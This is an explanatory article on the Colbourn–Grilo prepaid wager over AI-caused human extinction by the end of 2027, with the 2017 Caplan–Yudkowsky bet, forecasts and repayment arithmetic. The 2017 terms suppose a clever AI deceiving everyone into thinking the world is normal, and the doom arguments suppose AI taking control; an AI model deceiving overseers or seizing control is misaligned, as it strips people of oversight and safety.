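# The Colbourn–Grilo bet on AI doom by the end of 2027, and other bets like it

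## How a bet on the end of the world can pay out, and how this one came about

The Colbourn–Grilo bet is a public wager on whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity by the end of 2027. Vasco Grilo, who thinks it will not, announced the bet in June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion board of a movement that studies how to do the most good with money and effort. He had already paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Greg Colbourn, who chose PauseAI as the recipient, must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any heir is then alive. The bet is still open as of December 2026. In such bets, "doom" means human extinction or something close to it, and "p(doom)" is the probability a person gives to it.

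An ordinary bet on extinction is worthless to someone who expects extinction. Suppose two people each stake $100 on whether humanity survives until 2030. The pessimist pays if humanity survives, but if it doesn't, nobody is left to hand over the money or spend it. The pessimist can only lose, whatever the odds, so you can't tell what pessimists believe from their refusal to bet.

A prepaid doom bet gets round this by changing the order of the payments. "The optimist prepays the pessimist," as the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) put it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. The person who expects survival pays first, and gets the money back with a gain if the world has not ended by a set date. The pessimist can use the money in whatever time remains, and the optimist is owed money only if the world survives, when it can still be paid.

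### The 2017 model

Grilo took the design from a bet that Caplan made in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI may destroy humanity. Caplan published the terms on the blog EconLog. He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that does not pursue what humans want) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. A commenter on the post reported an earlier bet of this kind, having paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives it.

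Yudkowsky drafted the terms, and most of them deal with odd cases. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, whatever else has happened. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI they control. If everything looks normal at the deadline, the world counts as intact, even though a sufficiently clever AI might be deceiving everyone. If Yudkowsky dies, the debt passes to his main heir, but only if the heir has inherited more than $200.

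Each man can expect to gain from the bet. Yudkowsky gets $100 to use even if he is right, and Caplan doubles his money if Yudkowsky is wrong. Caplan thought of it mainly as a bet on interest rates. A sum that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, so he gains as long as he could not have earned 5.5% above inflation elsewhere. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, though far more likely than doomsday. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. His own answer was that two prominent people had gone on record with predictions, and he thought it was otherwise just a loan.

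The 2017 bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in the same comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky's half-joking idea was to use that winning streak to help humanity survive. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". When Colbourn made his bet seven years later, he meant his side literally.

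### What Colbourn believed

Colbourn founded the EA Hotel (now CEEALAR), a residence for people working on effective altruist projects. In his forum profile, he calls for a global moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. He has since written that he no longer considers himself an effective altruist because of what he sees as the movement's support for the AI company Anthropic.

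His best-known statement of the case is *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, from October 2023. In it, Colbourn (2023) estimated that AGI was 0 to 5 years away and that the probability of doom, given AGI, was about 90%. He specified that doom meant human extinction.

Colbourn based his short timeline largely on extrapolation. He estimated that the effective computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about 10.5-fold a year, with 4.2-fold coming from more computation and 2.5-fold from better algorithms. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had taken roughly 10^25 operations to train. Three years of growth at that rate gives 10^28 by 2025, and three more give 10^31 by 2028. He thought AGI probably lay within that range, and he did not expect money or data to run short. He also argued that once an AI could match a top AI engineer, it would speed up the building of its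 successors.

Colbourn based his 90% on four unsolved problems. Developers have to specify a safe goal ("outer alignment") and get the trained system to adopt it ("inner alignment"). They also have to keep people from misusing the system, and the many AIs and their owners have to avoid ruinous conflict with one another. Failure on any one of these is enough for doom. He thought the solutions would have to be close to perfect to work against a superhuman AI, and he asked when a less intelligent species had ever kept permanent control of a more intelligent one. He assigned nearly all of the remaining 10% to exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation.

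Other forum members thought the figure far too high. John Halstead pointed to surveys in which AI researchers put the risk from rogue AI at about 5%, and to a forecasting tournament in which professional forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and specialists put it at 3%. Colbourn answered that the tournament came before GPT-4, and that he had yet to see a mechanism that would justify such low numbers.

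Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a more damaging objection in April 2024, which was that neither side had a worked-out argument. In his view, Colbourn's line about doom flowing through the tiniest crack in our defences was a vague intuition, as were optimists' claims such as "collusion is hard" (for AIs) or "people will get more scared over time". Colbourn replied that his conclusion followed from the problems being unsolved and from superhuman AI being much more powerful than humanity, and that it should be possible to formalise the argument. Ngo answered that nobody had come anywhere near formalising it, and that the most obvious reason was that nobody can.

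Ngo's objection is strongest against the 90% figure. Four separate ways to fail are a reason to worry, but they do not by themselves justify an estimate of 90% rather than 40%. Colbourn had more or less conceded this the previous October, when he told another commenter that the post argued for doom as the default outcome, by which he meant any probability above 50%. The 90% was his own belief and is not derived in the post.

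### What Grilo believed

Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. When Colbourn asked how he got that figure, Grilo explained that a mammal species usually lasts about a million years, so the chance of extinction in any one year is about one in a million. He had seen no detailed quantitative model that would persuade him to go much higher. He then cut the figure tenfold, reasoning that humans currently have tight control over the development of AI.

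He also split the number into a 0.1% chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30% in a single year before the bet ended, and a 0.01% chance of extinction if that growth happened. These multiply to 10^-7, but they don't independently check the estimate, because Grilo said he chose them to be consistent with the figure he already had.

Colbourn was surprised that anyone could be so confident on this basis. He pointed out that there had been no significant technology for 99.99% of the last million years, so the lifespan of mammal species hardly seemed relevant. He thought a better comparison was what *Homo sapiens* did to the other, less intelligent hominids.

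Research on natural extinction supports both Grilo's starting figure and Colbourn's complaint about it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the yearly risk from natural causes using how long humans have survived. If that risk were high, humans would have been very unlikely to last 200,000 years. They concluded that it is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the bound to roughly one in 870,000, which is close to Grilo's one in a million and consistent with the record of other mammals. But they restricted the result to dangers that our ancestors also faced, and wrote that "no similar guarantee" holds for new ones, such as climate change and nuclear or biological war. Advanced AI is also a new danger,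 so the result doesn't cover it.

Human control over AI is a reason to lower an estimate of the risk from AI, but Grilo applied his tenfold cut to the rate at which mammals went extinct long before computers existed. That rate contains no information about AI. His number could still turn out to be about right, but the mammal extinction rate does not support it.

### How they made the deal

By his own account, Colbourn had kept an offer open on X for nearly a year to take money upfront and pay back double in five years. He was willing to go up to $250,000. One person had accepted, for about $30. He had also tried without success to interest Caplan, who eventually bet with him in 2026.

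Grilo did not know about the offer on X and came to the idea through his own giving. In his announcement of the bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) wrote that 78% of his donations so far had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on AI safety. He had since grown sceptical of such work and had come to think that money does the most good in animal welfare. If someone very worried about AI would take his money now and return twice as much later, he would have more to give to animals. He expected the bet to add about $8,700 to his donations, after allowing for some risk that he would not receive the full benefit. He estimated that spending this on campaigns for better treatment of chickens would improve some 71,500 chicken-years of life.

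On 5 April 2024 he put a proposal to Colbourn in the comments under the October post. He first worked out what Colbourn's stated views implied, assuming a 75% chance of AGI within five years, spread evenly at 15% a year. Multiplying by the 90% chance of doom given AGI gives 13.5% a year, which adds up to 50% after 3.70 years, around the end of 2027. This assumes that extinction immediately follows AGI; any delay would push the 50% point past the deadline.

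Grilo offered to send Colbourn $10,000 within days, in exchange for $19,000 if humans had not gone extinct by the end of 2027, with both sums in 2023 dollars. Grilo took Colbourn to believe that the chance of extinction by then was 50%, which would give Colbourn an expected gain of $500, the $10,000 minus half of $19,000. Grilo thought the chance was negligible, so he expected to gain $9,000. Both men could expect a profit because their probabilities of extinction in that period differed by a factor of more than a million.

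He said the bet made sense only if the money each man stood to lose would otherwise have been donated. A person who loses $19,000 of spending money may feel the loss much more than they would feel an equal gain. But a charity's next $10,000 does about as much good as its last, so a donor can judge the bet by its average result.

A forum member called Jason pointed out that "0-5 years away" need not mean AGI was certain within five years, and suggested giving Colbourn another 12 to 18 months. Grilo then corrected his figures, arriving at the 75%, and also added the protection against inflation.

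Colbourn accepted on 15 April. He wrote that he would give the money to PauseAI, because $10,000 there in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious, and wanted people who were sure that AI posed no near-term threat to put up their own money. Two days later he clarified that the bet covered only human extinction, not broader catastrophes, and Grilo agreed.

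By the time Grilo announced the bet in June, the sums had become €10,000 and €20,000. The money went directly to PauseAI, which has a Dutch foundation behind it. Grilo had looked for a Dutch donor to pass it on, because such a donor would have paid less income tax, but he found none. The deadline stayed at the end of 2027, although Colbourn's window for AGI ran to October 2028. Colbourn wrote under the announcement that he would have been more comfortable with five years from the date of the bet, but had made an exception so that the first bet of its kind would happen.

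## The terms of the bet and the odds they imply

Grilo published the short agreement on 4 June 2024. Under its terms, €20,000 falls due in January 2028 if Colbourn or an heir is alive at the end of 2027. In December 2027 Grilo will decide whether the money goes to him or to an organisation of his choice. He would prefer it to go straight to an organisation, because otherwise he would lose 10% of it in tax. If he has died by then, or cannot decide for some other reason, the money goes to the organisation he last named. In June 2024 that was The Humane League, a charity that campaigns for better treatment of farm animals.

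The two men put their full names under the terms as what Grilo called "informal signatures". In April he had wanted a third person to sign as well, but the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* include neither a third signature nor any collateral that Grilo could take if Colbourn did not pay.

### What cancels the debt

The debt depends only on whether Colbourn or an heir is alive. The condition does not mention AI, although the post's title is about AI killing everyone and the two men had agreed in April that they were betting on human extinction. If an asteroid wiped out humanity in 2027, nobody would owe Grilo anything. If an AI killed 99% of people and one of Colbourn's heirs survived, the heir would owe the full sum. Colbourn would also owe it if AI took permanent control of the world and left him alive, though many people who worry about AI would call that a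 catastrophe.

Leaving AI out of the condition makes little difference to these two bettors, because both thought extinction from other causes very unlikely. During the negotiation, Colbourn wrote that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) was the only thing likely to kill everyone. Grilo had put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion.

The mention of heirs matters more, because without it Colbourn's death from an ordinary cause would cancel the debt, and Grilo would be betting partly on Colbourn's health. The terms include heirs, so somebody will almost certainly owe the money as long as humanity survives. Unlike the 2017 terms, they do not make an heir's debt depend on how much the heir inherits.

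### What Colbourn would owe today

The final sum is €20,000 multiplied by the US consumer price index for December 2027 and divided by the index for April 2024. April was the latest month available when Grilo posted, since the May figure was not due until 12 June.

The index was 313.548 in April 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2024), and 337.511 in October 2026, the latest month in the bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Prices have therefore risen by 7.6%, or roughly 3% a year. Colbourn would owe about €21,530 based on the October figure, and about €22,300 in January 2028 if inflation continues at that pace.

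The formula adjusts a debt in euros for inflation in the United States, so if American prices rise faster than European ones, Colbourn will repay more than twice what he received, measured in European purchasing power. Grilo also did not specify whether to use the seasonally adjusted index or the unadjusted one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against using seasonally adjusted figures in agreements of this kind because it revises them for five years. The choice of index is likely to make only a small difference.

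A missing figure would be more awkward, because the two men made no provision for a gap in December 2027. The bureau has no index for October 2025, when a lapse in government funding stopped it from collecting the data. Even if the December figure is published on schedule, it will probably not appear until around the middle of January, which leaves Colbourn about two weeks to work out the sum and pay it.

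### Colbourn's break-even point

The €20,000 is adjusted for inflation, so Grilo doubles his money in real terms if Colbourn pays. The repayment multiple (the sum owed on survival divided by the sum paid at the start, after inflation) is therefore 2. Grilo counted 3.67 years from the start of June 2024 to the end of January 2028, so the yearly real interest rate r satisfies (1 + r)^3.67 = 2. This gives a rate of about 20.8%, nearly four times the rate in Caplan's 2017 bet.

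If a euro in 2028 is worth as much to Colbourn, after inflation, as a euro in 2024, his break-even probability of doom is 50%. PauseAI gets €10,000 for certain, and he pays €20,000 only if humanity survives. With a probability of doom p, his average cost is therefore €20,000 × (1 − p), which equals €10,000 when p is 50%. He gains on average only if p is higher. Under Grilo's first offer, which asked for €19,000 rather than €20,000, the break-even probability would have been about 47%. The increase removed the small profit that Colbourn could have expected.

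Colbourn, however, much preferred PauseAI to have the money in 2024 rather than later. Part of that preference may come from the fear that nobody will be around to spend the later money, a risk the calculation above already includes. But suppose he thinks that, even if humanity survives, a euro in 2024 does as much good as k euros in 2028. His break-even probability of doom then falls to 1 − k/2, which is 40% if k is 1.2 and zero if k is 2. Someone who thinks early money does twice as much good could therefore take Colbourn's side while being certain that humanity will survive. So his acceptance does not by itself show that he put doom above 50%.

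In a comment under the announcement, Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay because of doom at 50%. In another comment he called the world "maybe 60% doomed", without giving a date. He also gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting more than five years. If the risk is the same every year, a 50% risk over five years means about 39% by the end of 2027.

These figures aren't quite consistent, but they all put Colbourn fairly near break-even. At 60% he would gain €2,000 on average, at 50% he would gain nothing, and at 39% he would lose about €2,200. Grilo thought Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so that Colbourn expected to "lose a little bit of money". Colbourn's better-known figure of 90% is conditional on AGI arriving, so it can't be converted directly into these odds.

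### Grilo's break-even point

Grilo would otherwise have kept his €10,000 in a global stock index fund. Global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, €10,000 would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or about 1.20, over the length of the bet. Grilo was not worried about donating later, because Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, expected donations in that field to do almost as much good in January 2028 as in 2024.

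The bet pays 2 where shares would pay 1.20, so Grilo needs at least a 60% chance of being paid for the bet to match shares. He gets the money only if humanity survives and Colbourn then pays. If Colbourn is certain to pay, the bet is better than shares at any probability of doom below about 40%. Grilo was not certain that Colbourn would pay, and expected to realise 90% of the bet's potential benefit. If this means a 90% chance of payment given survival, the chance of survival must be at least 0.598 / 0.9, or about 66%, so the probability of doom can be at most about 34%.

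Grilo thought the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay was far larger than the risk that the world would end. He allowed for a 10% shortfall in payment, which is more than 200,000 times his estimate of the chance of extinction, about four in ten million over the whole bet.

Shares have since done much better than he assumed. The fund returned 13.77% in the year to May 2025 and 30.18% in the year to May 2026, according to Vanguard, which runs it. Together, these dollar returns come to about 48%, or nearly 40% after inflation. If the fund only keeps up with inflation after May 2026, Grilo will have needed almost a 70% chance of payment to do better than shares. He could not have known this in 2024. He still comes out ahead if Colbourn pays in full, but by less than he expected.

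Grilo estimated $8,720 in extra donations by taking 90% of €20,000, subtracting his €10,000, and converting the remaining €8,000 into dollars. He did not subtract what the €10,000 would have earned in shares. Subtracting that too, at his own 5% rate, lowers the gain to about $6,600.

### What the odds can tell us about belief

The table gives each side's average result at different probabilities of doom, in April 2024 prices. Grilo's column is based on his 5% return on shares and a 90% chance of payment. Colbourn's column is based on the assumptions that he pays if he survives and that he values early and late money equally.

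| Probability of doom by the end of 2027 | Average gain on Grilo's side, compared with shares | Average gain on Colbourn's side |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 10 million (Grilo's estimate) | €6,000 | −€10,000 |
| 1% | €5,900 | −€9,800 |
| 10% | €4,200 | −€8,000 |
| 25% | €1,500 | −€5,000 |
| 34% | −€100 | −€3,200 |
| 50% | −€3,000 | €0 |
| 60% | −€4,800 | €2,000 |

People who care only about the money should take Colbourn's side if they put the chance of doom above 50%, Grilo's side if they put it below about a third, and neither side if they put it in between. Grilo's willingness to bet is therefore good evidence that he put doom below about a third, but it doesn't show how far below. Someone alarmed enough to give humanity a 10% chance of dying out by the end of 2027 would still expect to make €4,200 by betting on survival. The only evidence that Grilo's probability is closer to one in ten million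 is his own statement.

Different odds would not solve this problem, because prepaid doom bets are poor at measuring small probabilities. Suppose payment is certain and shares return 5% a year. Someone who thinks doom is practically impossible should accept any repayment multiple above 1.196, while someone who puts it at 1% should require at least 1.208. On a stake of €10,000, those repayments differ by only €120, and an error of 0.3 percentage points a year in the forecast for shares would hide the difference. Someone who puts doom at 10% should require 1.33, which is easier to distinguish, but only if the bettors agree closely about share returns and trust each other to pay.

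Most people who work on the dangers of AI would also belong on Grilo's side. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey connected with a summit on existential risk. Their median probability for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The bet covers only extinction, and only until the end of 2027, so anyone who answered 25% or less must put the probability of doom within the bet's period no higher than that, which is below Grilo's limit of 34%. Most respondents would probably put it far lower, because their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033.

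The respondents had mostly chosen to work on these risks, so they are probably more worried than AI experts in general. Even so, at least half of them could expect to profit from a bet against Colbourn. Some people who worry about AI offered to make such a bet. One of them, a self-described "AI-concerned" commenter under Grilo's announcement, said they would probably bet on survival too, for anything from $100 to $10,000.

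## Whether the bet made sense for Colbourn: the argument on the EA Forum

Several forum members wanted Grilo's side of the bet, but others couldn't see why Colbourn had taken the other side. "No beliefs make this rational for Greg," one wrote in a comment on the post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Another called the bet a sure loss for Colbourn, because he has to pay if he is wrong and will be dead if he is right.

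The sure-loss complaint leaves out the €10,000 that PauseAI received in 2024. Colbourn hoped this money would help prevent or at least delay doom, which would be worth far more to him than the €20,000. Critics with better objections accepted that he had a good use for the money but asked why he had paid so much to get it.

### Why not take out a loan?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a forum member, thought it was a bad bet even if Colbourn was right about AI. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about €15,000 four years later. PauseAI would have had the same money at the same time, and Colbourn would have owed less.

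Colbourn would not have to repay either Grilo or a bank after extinction, so the bet has no advantage over a loan in that respect. Scott Sumner had made the point about bank loans when discussing the 2017 bet. Grilo seems to have thought the bet did have this advantage. When a member called Ryan first suggested a loan in April, Grilo answered that Colbourn could expect to lose purchasing power by borrowing but to gain it by betting.

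Suppose Colbourn could borrow €10,000 at 10% a year above inflation and repay everything in January 2028. He would owe €10,000 × 1.10^3.67, or about €14,200. If the probability of doom is p, the loan costs him €14,200 × (1 − p) on average, and the bet costs €20,000 × (1 − p). That is €7,100 against €10,000 at 50%, and €1,420 against €2,000 at 90%. The loan is 29% cheaper at any probability of doom, so Colbourn can't defend the bet by being more certain of doom. The bet is the better deal only if he can't borrow for less than 20.8% a year above inflation.

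The same reasoning applies if money stops mattering because there is unlimited plenty. The blog post *doom loans* counts such a utopia as "doom" for this purpose, since nobody there would care about being repaid. Under Grilo's terms Colbourn would still owe the €20,000, but he would hardly miss it, just as he would hardly miss the money needed to repay a loan.

Stein-Perlman's argument depends on Colbourn being able to repay a loan in one sum at the end. Many personal loans require monthly instalments, which he would have to keep paying until doom. At the same 10% rate, he would owe 44 instalments of about €270, or €11,900 in total. If he put doom at 50%, with the same risk every month, he would expect to pay about €8,500 of that, which is still less than the €10,000 he would expect to pay Grilo. If he put doom above about 62%, the bet would be cheaper than the instalment loan, even before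 counting what he could have earned by investing the instalments instead. So someone very confident of doom could have a reason to prefer Grilo's terms to an ordinary personal loan.

Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. If so, there was no cheap bank loan to compare with the bet, and Colbourn could not borrow from a bank against his home. Jason, the member who had questioned Grilo's reading of Colbourn's timeline, had suggested that earlier.

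However, he already had a loan against cryptocurrency through an online service called Aave, and he wrote that he could extend it. The interest was about 10% a year, and he worried that it might rise above 15% and that something might happen to the assets he had pledged. Even at 15% above inflation for the whole period, the loan would cost less than the bet. He would repay about €16,700, which is €3,300 less than he would owe Grilo. His worry about the pledged assets is more reasonable, since Grilo asked for no collateral and a borrower should expect to pay extra for that.

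Stein-Perlman also suggested a way to borrow through the stock market. Someone with €20,000 in shares could take out €10,000 to spend and replace it with €10,000 of borrowed money, so that they still owned €20,000 of shares. Colbourn objected that a 50% fall in the market would wipe out the investor's own stake, that the borrowing might be expensive, and that he had hardly heard of anyone doing it. Caplan, writing about his own bet with Colbourn in 2026, had not met any AI doomers who claimed to be borrowing heavily, and he thought they obviously would if they took their view seriously. But even people who put the chance of doom at 60% have to plan for a 40% chance that they will have to repay their debts.

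Grilo pointed out that Colbourn did not have to choose between a loan and the bet. A borrower can take the cheapest loans first, then add the bet once the next loan would cost as much. This is a good defence for someone who has run out of cheaper credit, but it doesn't fit Colbourn very well because he had said he could extend his Aave loan.

A member called mlsbt defended the bet differently, suggesting that Colbourn might value the donations to animal welfare that his repayment would fund. Another commenter asked how much he would have to value them. Grilo's savings would have grown to about €12,000 in shares, so the bet adds about €8,000 to what he can give if Colbourn pays in full. Colbourn would save €5,800 by taking the 10% loan instead. By his own values, the bet is better than the loan if he thinks a euro for animal charities does at least 72% as much good as a euro in his own hands.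 Colbourn approved of Grilo's concern for animals, but wrote that he would have made the bet whatever the other side planned to do with the winnings.

### Why not give his own money?

Stein-Perlman also suggested that Colbourn simply donate €10,000 of his own. If he couldn't spare that much, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have €20,000 in four years.

A donation from savings costs Colbourn whatever those savings would have become by January 2028. The probability of doom again doesn't affect the comparison, provided that he would otherwise have kept the money until then, because after extinction he could not use savings or be harmed by debts. The donation costs him the same as the bet if the savings would have doubled in value after inflation, and less if they would have grown more slowly.

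The table shows what each way of getting €10,000 to PauseAI in June 2024 would cost Colbourn if humanity survives. All growth and interest rates are adjusted for inflation, and each of the two loans is repayable in a single payment.

| Source of the €10,000 | Cost to Colbourn in January 2028 |
|---|---|
| Savings that would have grown by 5% a year | €12,000 |
| Loan at 10% a year | €14,200 |
| Loan at 15% a year | €16,700 |
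| The bet | €20,000 |
| Savings that would have tripled | €30,000 |

Colbourn expected his investment strategy, which he called high-risk, to return more than 200% over the period if humanity survived, much more than shares usually return. He wrote that it would be enough for one in ten of his start-up investments to take off, or for cryptocurrency to more than double again. If €10,000 of his savings triples, he can pay Grilo €20,000 and have €10,000 left, whereas he would have nothing left if he had donated the savings.

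That is a good answer to the suggestion that he give his own money, but it strengthens the case for a loan. With the 10% loan he would have €15,800 left instead of €10,000. The argument also has little to do with AI. Someone certain that humanity would survive could take Colbourn's side for the same reason, if they were confident enough about their start-ups. Stein-Perlman had already said that such a bet could suit someone betting on high investment returns, "not really on doom". Colbourn admitted that there was "some element of this" for him, but his main reason was to make doom less likely.

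Colbourn's strong preference for giving to PauseAI early would justify the bet if his only alternative were to give it nothing until 2028. But PauseAI could also have had €10,000 in June 2024 through a loan or a donation, so this preference is no reason to choose the bet over either of those.

### What if he sets the repayment aside?

Commenters also discussed an argument they attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, from an online exchange with Colbourn, that a pessimist who locks up the repayment gains nothing from the bet. Suppose Colbourn has €20,000. He takes €10,000 from Grilo, gives it to PauseAI, and locks away his own €20,000 to make sure he can repay Grilo. If doom comes, he dies without having been able to use it. If he had instead given PauseAI €10,000 of his own, he would have had the other €10,000 to spend in the time left.

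Stein-Perlman made the same point more generally. Money is no use to someone who expects doom until they spend it, and anyone who keeps enough savings to repay the debt could have spent those savings instead of borrowing. The bet therefore helps a pessimist only if they will run out of their own money before the debt is due, or if they can invest at a high return.

Colbourn replied that he intended to keep about half of his money for more than five years anyway, because he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting that long. If doom comes, locking up money he would not have spent costs him nothing. But if humanity survives, he loses €20,000 of that reserve, whereas a donation would have cost him €10,000 plus whatever that money would have earned. In that case, the bet is better for him than donating only if his savings would more than double, which they can't do as cash in a locked account.

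The bet Colbourn actually made avoids the problem because the terms do not require him to set anything aside, so he can invest his money or spend it on stopping AI. As a result, Grilo has to trust that Colbourn will have the €20,000 in January 2028.

### The bet as a signal

Colbourn wrote that "the major motivation is signalling" and said he was not looking for the cheapest way to raise money. Signalling means giving something up in public to show that a belief is sincere, which a private loan would not have done. He paid for the publicity with roughly the extra cost of the bet over a 10% loan, which is €5,800 if humanity survives, or €2,900 on average if he puts doom at 50%.

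The attention the bet drew may have justified the terms Colbourn accepted. The announcement received more than 50 comments, and one commenter took this interest as evidence that the bet served Colbourn's purpose, even if he could have found much better odds. Colbourn said it would be a win if even one more person came to take near-term doom as seriously as he did.

He also thought a smaller sum would not have had the same effect, because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already bet $100. When Caplan (2017) announced that bet, a commenter called Silas Barta mocked the stake as a way to signal sincerity about the most important matters by betting trivial sums.

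Colbourn had wanted a different opponent from Grilo. He had designed the offer for "enemies, not friends", and hoped that an effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, would take it. Most of the offers he received came from effective altruists. He thought betting against people who already saw AI as a danger, but a smaller one than he did, was a weaker signal than betting against someone who dismissed the idea entirely.

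Some commenters objected to bets made for publicity. One found it "slightly bad" when people take a bet that loses money on average, present it as a judgement about the facts, and hope to make up the loss in marketing for their cause. Another agreed that such bets make it harder to learn what people really believe from how they bet. The first commenter gave a more extreme example, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days.

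The post *Should you announce your bets publicly?* uses an unnamed bet of this kind as an example. When bitcoins cost about $30,000, one person agrees to buy one for $1 million in 90 days. Someone who expected the price to pass $1 million could have bought 33 bitcoins with that money immediately. The bet makes sense only if the buyer wants something besides profit, such as attention, so the odds are a poor guide to what the buyer believes.

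Another of the post's examples is a seven-year loan at 15% a year, which the two sides treated as a bet on how soon AI would transform the world. The post's author objected, as Stein-Perlman did to Colbourn, that the borrower could have found a cheaper loan. The author added that agreeing to lend reveals just as little about the lender's beliefs. Ordinary loans cost much less than 15%, so anyone could borrow at the ordinary rate, lend at 15%, and keep the difference, whatever they thought about AI.

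Colbourn denied that his bet lost money on average, because he saw a 50% chance that he would never have to repay and expected his investments to more than double. But this argument only compares the bet with doing nothing. He was still paying more than he needed to, and the critics were right that this makes his odds harder to interpret.

I think the complaint about presentation is weaker in his case, because he was open about why he bet and people who know his reasons can allow for them. In April, replying to Jason's suggestion of a home loan, he wrote that the signalling value was "pretty important", and he repeated the point under the announcement. The critic who brought up bitcoin gave him credit for being unusually public.

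The bet is good evidence that Colbourn cares a great deal about halting AI, but weaker evidence of how likely he thinks doom is by the end of 2027. Someone who thought doom practically impossible would lose €10,000 on average by taking his side, so taking it is some evidence that he believes the risk is real. But a committed campaigner might gladly spend that much to draw attention to the cause.

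*Should you announce your bets publicly?* recommended more anonymous betting, with a trusted third party to settle the result if necessary. Anonymity would remove the temptation to show off, but also Colbourn's main reason to bet. A commenter on the post saw nothing wrong with public figures using bets to stay interesting, so long as everyone understands that public actions have mixed motives.

### Would Colbourn pay?

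Grilo needed to receive about 60% of the repayment to do as well as he expected from shares. A commenter called Sasha, who did not expect doom, explained why Grilo might not get that much. Someone who thinks the world will end within four years has little reason to worry about a bad reputation in the meantime. An altruist has an even stronger reason to default. If the money could help prevent extinction, it would seem crazy not to spend it all and deal with the broken promise in the unlikely event that humanity survived.

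Colbourn rejected this. He wrote that only an "immoral sociopath" who didn't care what others thought would gain by spending everything and refusing to pay. He told Sasha that he wouldn't behave that way even if he put the chance of doom above 90%, because people grabbing short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger from AI.

His answer is reassuring about whether he would want to pay, since someone who campaigns in public will have good reason to protect his reputation in January 2028, after the deadline has passed. But he may not be able to pay. If AI looks terrifying in the autumn of 2027 and he spends all he has on trying to stop it, he may have nothing left in January, however honest he is. He did say, though, that he had significant investments and could sell a rental house as a last resort.

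Grilo expected the risk from AI to look much the same in 2027 as in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more worried and would pay. His confidence in Colbourn as a debtor therefore depended partly on his own optimism about AI. If AI becomes much more alarming without killing everyone, Grilo wins the bet but is less likely to be paid. A commenter called Sam had warned Caplan about this in 2017, arguing that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was connected to how devoted he was to his views on AI. Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the risk that the two sides would forget the bet or not bother to settle it mattered more than interest rates or the end of the world.

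Colbourn's altruistic reasons for betting also reassured Grilo. He liked that his money went to an organisation, which made the payment feel like one of his usual donations and made it easier to justify to his family.

### House, escrow or smart contract

Other people who wanted to bet with Colbourn asked for more than his promise to pay. One commenter would consider betting $1,000 to $10,000, but only if something like a building secured the debt.

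A house works well as collateral because the owner can keep living in it or renting it out. Colbourn offered his in April, if Grilo was willing to do the paperwork. By June he had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court would probably not enforce such a contract.

He also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the bet is settled. Both sides have to trust the third party, and neither can use the money in the meantime. Colbourn preferred to keep his wealth in cryptocurrency, which made escrow more complicated.

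A smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out automatically, would need collateral worth far more than the debt, because cryptocurrency prices can collapse. To guarantee €20,000, Colbourn would have to lock up €40,000 to cover a 50% fall, or €100,000 to cover an 80% fall. Yudkowsky's objection applies to both escrow and smart contracts, because they make the bet safer for the optimist by tying up money that the pessimist wanted to use.

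Jason doubted that the arrangement would legally count as a bet. He suggested that a version secured on Colbourn's house might be "a plain old promissory note backed by a mortgage", with the whole sum due at the end. He thought the exception for extinction would make no difference, since nobody would be performing contracts after human extinction anyway. On this view, lawyers would describe the arrangement the same way Stein-Perlman did.

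Calling the deal a loan would not necessarily make it enforceable. Jason warned that a court might still treat it as gambling or find the interest rate illegally high. He estimated the rate at about 14% a year for Colbourn's original offer of double the money in five years, and the final terms work out at more than 20%. A loan secured on a house might also break the rules on mortgage lending, which require formalities to protect borrowers and warn other lenders. Even a valid claim might be worth little, because many places make it hard to force the sale of someone's main home and other creditors might have to be paid first. He advised both men to consult a lawyer where Colbourn lived. By March 2025 the forum had a legal template for a conditional gift, intended as an alternative to wagers on AI doom.

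Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved. He had told Grilo he could trash it publicly if the money didn't arrive. Grilo agreed and went ahead without collateral.

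## Other bets on AI doom, 2023 to 2026

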